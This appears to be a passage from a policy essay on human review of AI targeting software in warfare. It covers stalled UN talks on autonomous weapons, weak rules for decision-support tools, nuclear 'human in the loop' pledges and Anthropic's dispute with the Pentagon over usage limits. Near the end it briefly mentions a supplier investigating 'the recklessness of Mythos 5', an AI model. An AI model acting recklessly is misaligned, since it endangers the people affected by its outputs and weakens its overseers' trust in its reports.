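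On 21 November the conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states will decide only afterwards whether the result is binding. The Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference called the new mandate a "significant step forward". It does go further than the previous one, which was only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025). But each of the treaty's 128 parties can still block the outcome. ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate, and Løvold, who favours a treaty, thinks supporters now have to pursue it elsewhere.

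### Is existing law enough?

Russia argued at the conference that humanitarian law already governs autonomous technologies, according to JURIST. Russia had also insisted in an earlier paper on balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

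The claim that existing law suffices is stronger for decision support than for autonomous weapons. The duty to verify targets binds whoever plans or decides on an attack, so it covers the two-minute reviewer, whom the Geneva draft leaves out. The review time it requires can also vary with the target. Two minutes may be plenty for a rocket launcher firing from an empty field but far too little for a building in a city. A fixed minimum set by treaty would not suit both cases.

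Whether the reviewer did enough under the law depends on what else was feasible and who else had checked. If the building had been on a target list for a month, someone could have spent ten minutes reading the reports, though that person need not be the reviewer. If an analyst spent a day verifying the building from fresh sources, and the reviewer only has to confirm that nothing has changed, two minutes might be enough. If everyone else also relied on the summary, the armed force has probably failed in its duty, even though each person followed the procedure.

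Existing law does little to make anyone check before an attack. Outsiders usually judge what was feasible afterward, from facts that the attacker controls. The Pentagon, for example, has not published its inquiry into the Minab strike. By contrast, an auditor can check compliance with detailed rules before a war, such as whether a screen shows the age of the data or whether reviewers have completed their training. States that consider existing law sufficient could accept such rules as a way of carrying it out. Their resistance in September to a clause on human review suggests that the disagreement is about more than whether the law already applies.

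### Rules that do cover decision support

Some political commitments cover more than the rules on autonomous weapons do, mainly because they are not binding. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, expressly includes decision-support systems. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI to make "appropriate context-informed judgments" and guard against automation bias. This covers competence, but the declaration does not address how much time those people have to decide, or whether they can refuse without harming their careers.

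The UN General Assembly's Resolution 79/239 of December 2024 also covers military AI in general. It affirms that international law applies at every stage of a system's life, but does not specify what a person who approves a strike must know. The Assembly's separate resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons have called for more talks, but none of the resolutions on either subject binds states.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reports that governments have paid growing attention to military AI as a whole since 2023, including at a series of summits called REAIM. But support for the summits' texts has fallen. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* says that more than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the 2024 text, while only 35 of 85 signed its successor at the third summit, which SIPRI dates to February 2026.

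Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI includes a principle that fits the reviewer's problem better than most. Under it, the outputs of AI systems "must be appropriately understood by relevant individuals". A reviewer who cannot tell where the label "command post" came from arguably does not understand the output. But "appropriately" gives the ministry a lot of discretion over how much understanding is enough, and Britain's more specific promise of "context-appropriate human involvement" concerns weapons that identify, select and attack targets.

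British forces are trying to speed up targeting. The government has promised a Digital Targeting Web for 2027, a network that connects sensors, commanders and weapons. In *Autonomous military targeting* (November 2026), Overton criticised Britain's plans for autonomous targeting on behalf of the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, raising concerns about human control, civilian casualties and the Ministry of Defence's failure to record civilian harm. The lack of records may be the most serious concern. The ministry has acknowledged only one civilian death from years of air strikes on Islamic State, so British forces have little evidence of how well their reviewers catch mistakes.

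### Nuclear weapons

Commitments on nuclear weapons are firmer, but they also focus on whether a person is present. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar joint commitment that year. In November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is narrower because it does not cover the information leaders use to decide.

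The word "informing" matters because software could influence a nuclear decision before anyone makes it. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, note that the major nuclear powers seem to agree that humans should make the decision but have not ruled out AI in early warning. Supporters hope that faster detection will give leaders more time, since a missile usually arrives within 30 minutes of launch. Amoroso and colleagues reply that people must check the machine's warning, and that warnings from an opaque system take longer to check. If AI detects a launch four minutes sooner but checking its warning takes six minutes longer, the president has two minutes less to decide.

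An officer who confirmed such a warning in two minutes from a screen summary would still be in the loop. The commitments do not require that the officer have a second source, like the radar Petrov could consult. In March 2026 Denise Garcia, a member of a global commission on military AI, went further and called for a ban on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*. Whether the ban would also cover AI in early warning depends on whether the warning counts as part of the decision.

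### What a two-minute approval satisfies

The reviewer would pass most of these rules, and would fall outside some of them altogether.

| Rule | Does it cover the reviewer? | Is two minutes enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Only as someone who authorises a weapon, not as a user of targeting software | Probably, if "appropriate care" means following the procedure |
| Geneva draft (December 2025) | Probably not, because a person approves each target | Does not arise |
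| Political Declaration | Yes, but it is not binding | Yes, if the course covered the software's limits and automation bias |
| Britain's 2022 principles | Yes, in British forces | Doubtful, if the reviewer cannot tell where the label came from |
| Nuclear commitments | Only if the weapon is nuclear | Yes, because a person is in the loop |
| Humanitarian law | Yes | Not if further checks were feasible and nobody made them |

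No instrument in the table sets a minimum time. Humanitarian law comes closest because it requires "feasible" checks, however long those take. Several of the others call for training, the easiest requirement for an armed force to meet and document.

A reviewer's power to refuse is harder to judge from the text of a rule. The reviewer has a "reject" button, and soldiers must refuse manifestly unlawful orders. But a mistaken label does not look manifestly unlawful in a two-minute summary. The reviewer's superiors may also count approvals. Amoroso and colleagues quote an Israeli source from +972 Magazine's reporting who complained that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". None of the rules in the table prohibits judging reviewers that way.

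### Extending the rules to decision support

Blanchard and Bruun of SIPRI set out three options. Governments could add decision-support systems to the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate international process, or take no specific approach.

Adding them to the Geneva talks would save drafting, because the clauses on interfaces, training and automation bias would need few changes. But states would have to rewrite the draft's description of the systems it covers, and Just Security observed in July that nobody can agree even on what "autonomous weapons" means. They would also face the same vetoes under the consensus rule. A separate process could avoid that rule and perhaps proceed without the most reluctant powers, but it would then leave out some of the armed forces that use these systems most. If states took no specific approach, only humanitarian law and whatever each country adds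 would govern the reviewer.

Blanchard and Bruun consider all three options defensible and think the choice will depend on political will. They recommend that states at least consider a dedicated process, draw on lessons from the debate on autonomous weapons, and commission research on problems specific to decision support. The November result makes the Geneva option look the least promising for now.

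Amoroso and colleagues describe in more detail what any of these routes could require. They start from meaningful human control, the requirement that people have enough information, time and power to determine how force is used. Campaigners developed this standard for autonomous weapons, and Amoroso and colleagues want to extend it to decision support. They argue that existing international law can already be read to require this, but that states should write it into a treaty or, failing that, into national doctrine and military manuals.

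Their most useful distinction is between inherent and induced time pressure. In nuclear early warning, the pressure is inherent because the missile is already on its way. In Gaza, they argue, commanders induced it by expecting people to keep up with the software. Israeli sources described a rise from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. The pressure on the two-minute reviewer is also induced. At 30 files an hour, the reviewer covers 240 files in an eight-hour shift. If the reviewer also spent ten minutes on the reports underlying each file, the same work would take 48 hours, so the headquarters would need six reviewers instead of one or would have to approve fewer targets.

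They go too far in arguing that, because Lavender reportedly made errors in about 10% of cases, Israel accepted the virtual certainty of attacking people it had no right to attack and so broke the rules on distinction and proportionality. Any army that carries out thousands of strikes can be virtually certain of some mistakes, with or without software. The 10% error rate is alarming mainly because more checking could apparently have lowered it. That makes it strong evidence of inadequate precautions, but it does not by itself show that every strike was unlawful.

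They propose three measures: systems designed around human users, clearly distributed responsibility within the chain of command, and training against both personal and institutional causes of automation bias. For the reviewer, this could mean a screen that shows the sources behind the label, and a named commander responsible for the two-minute pace. Making a commander responsible is probably the most valuable measure, because the reviewer cannot change the pace. Military manuals could require any commander who imposes a time limit to record why the enemy's actions, rather than the target list, made it necessary. Air-defence crews could still act in seconds, but it would be harder to rush approval of a strike on a fixed building.

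### Can a supplier set limits?

Companies that make targeting software might try to restrict it if governments will not. Anthropic, whose Claude model reportedly ranks targets within Maven, sought assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November 2026 analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic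 requested a rehearing by the full court, according to The Next Web's October 2026 report *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

The California court objected to the government's motive, while the appeals court accepted the government's account of the risk, so the rulings do not directly contradict each other. But the appeals ruling gives other suppliers a strong reason not to insist on limits, because a company that has won on free speech grounds can still lose the Pentagon's business.

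The June memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz link the rule to the Anthropic dispute in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. They note that the memorandum leaves accountability for military AI within the chain of command, not with outside regulators.

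The government has good reasons for part of this. A force cannot rely on software that a company might switch off during a battle, and voters cannot remove a company's chief executive who sets limits on a war. The ban on undisclosed changes may even help reviewers, because their knowledge of a model's mistakes is of little use if the supplier quietly replaces it. But a supplier may find a fault that its customer has missed, as Anthropic did when it investigated the recklessness of Mythos 5. A contract could deny the supplier an off switch and still forbid uses for which the model is unfit, but the Pentagon rejected limits of that kind as well.

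Anthropic's two conditions concerned autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Neither covers a model that recommends a building as a target for a person to approve, so winning both would have changed nothing for a reviewer with two minutes to decide. A supplier worried about decision support would have to ask for different terms, such as a display that always shows the age of the data, or a draft legal justification that stays hidden until the reviewer has written down an independent view. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic asked for either.
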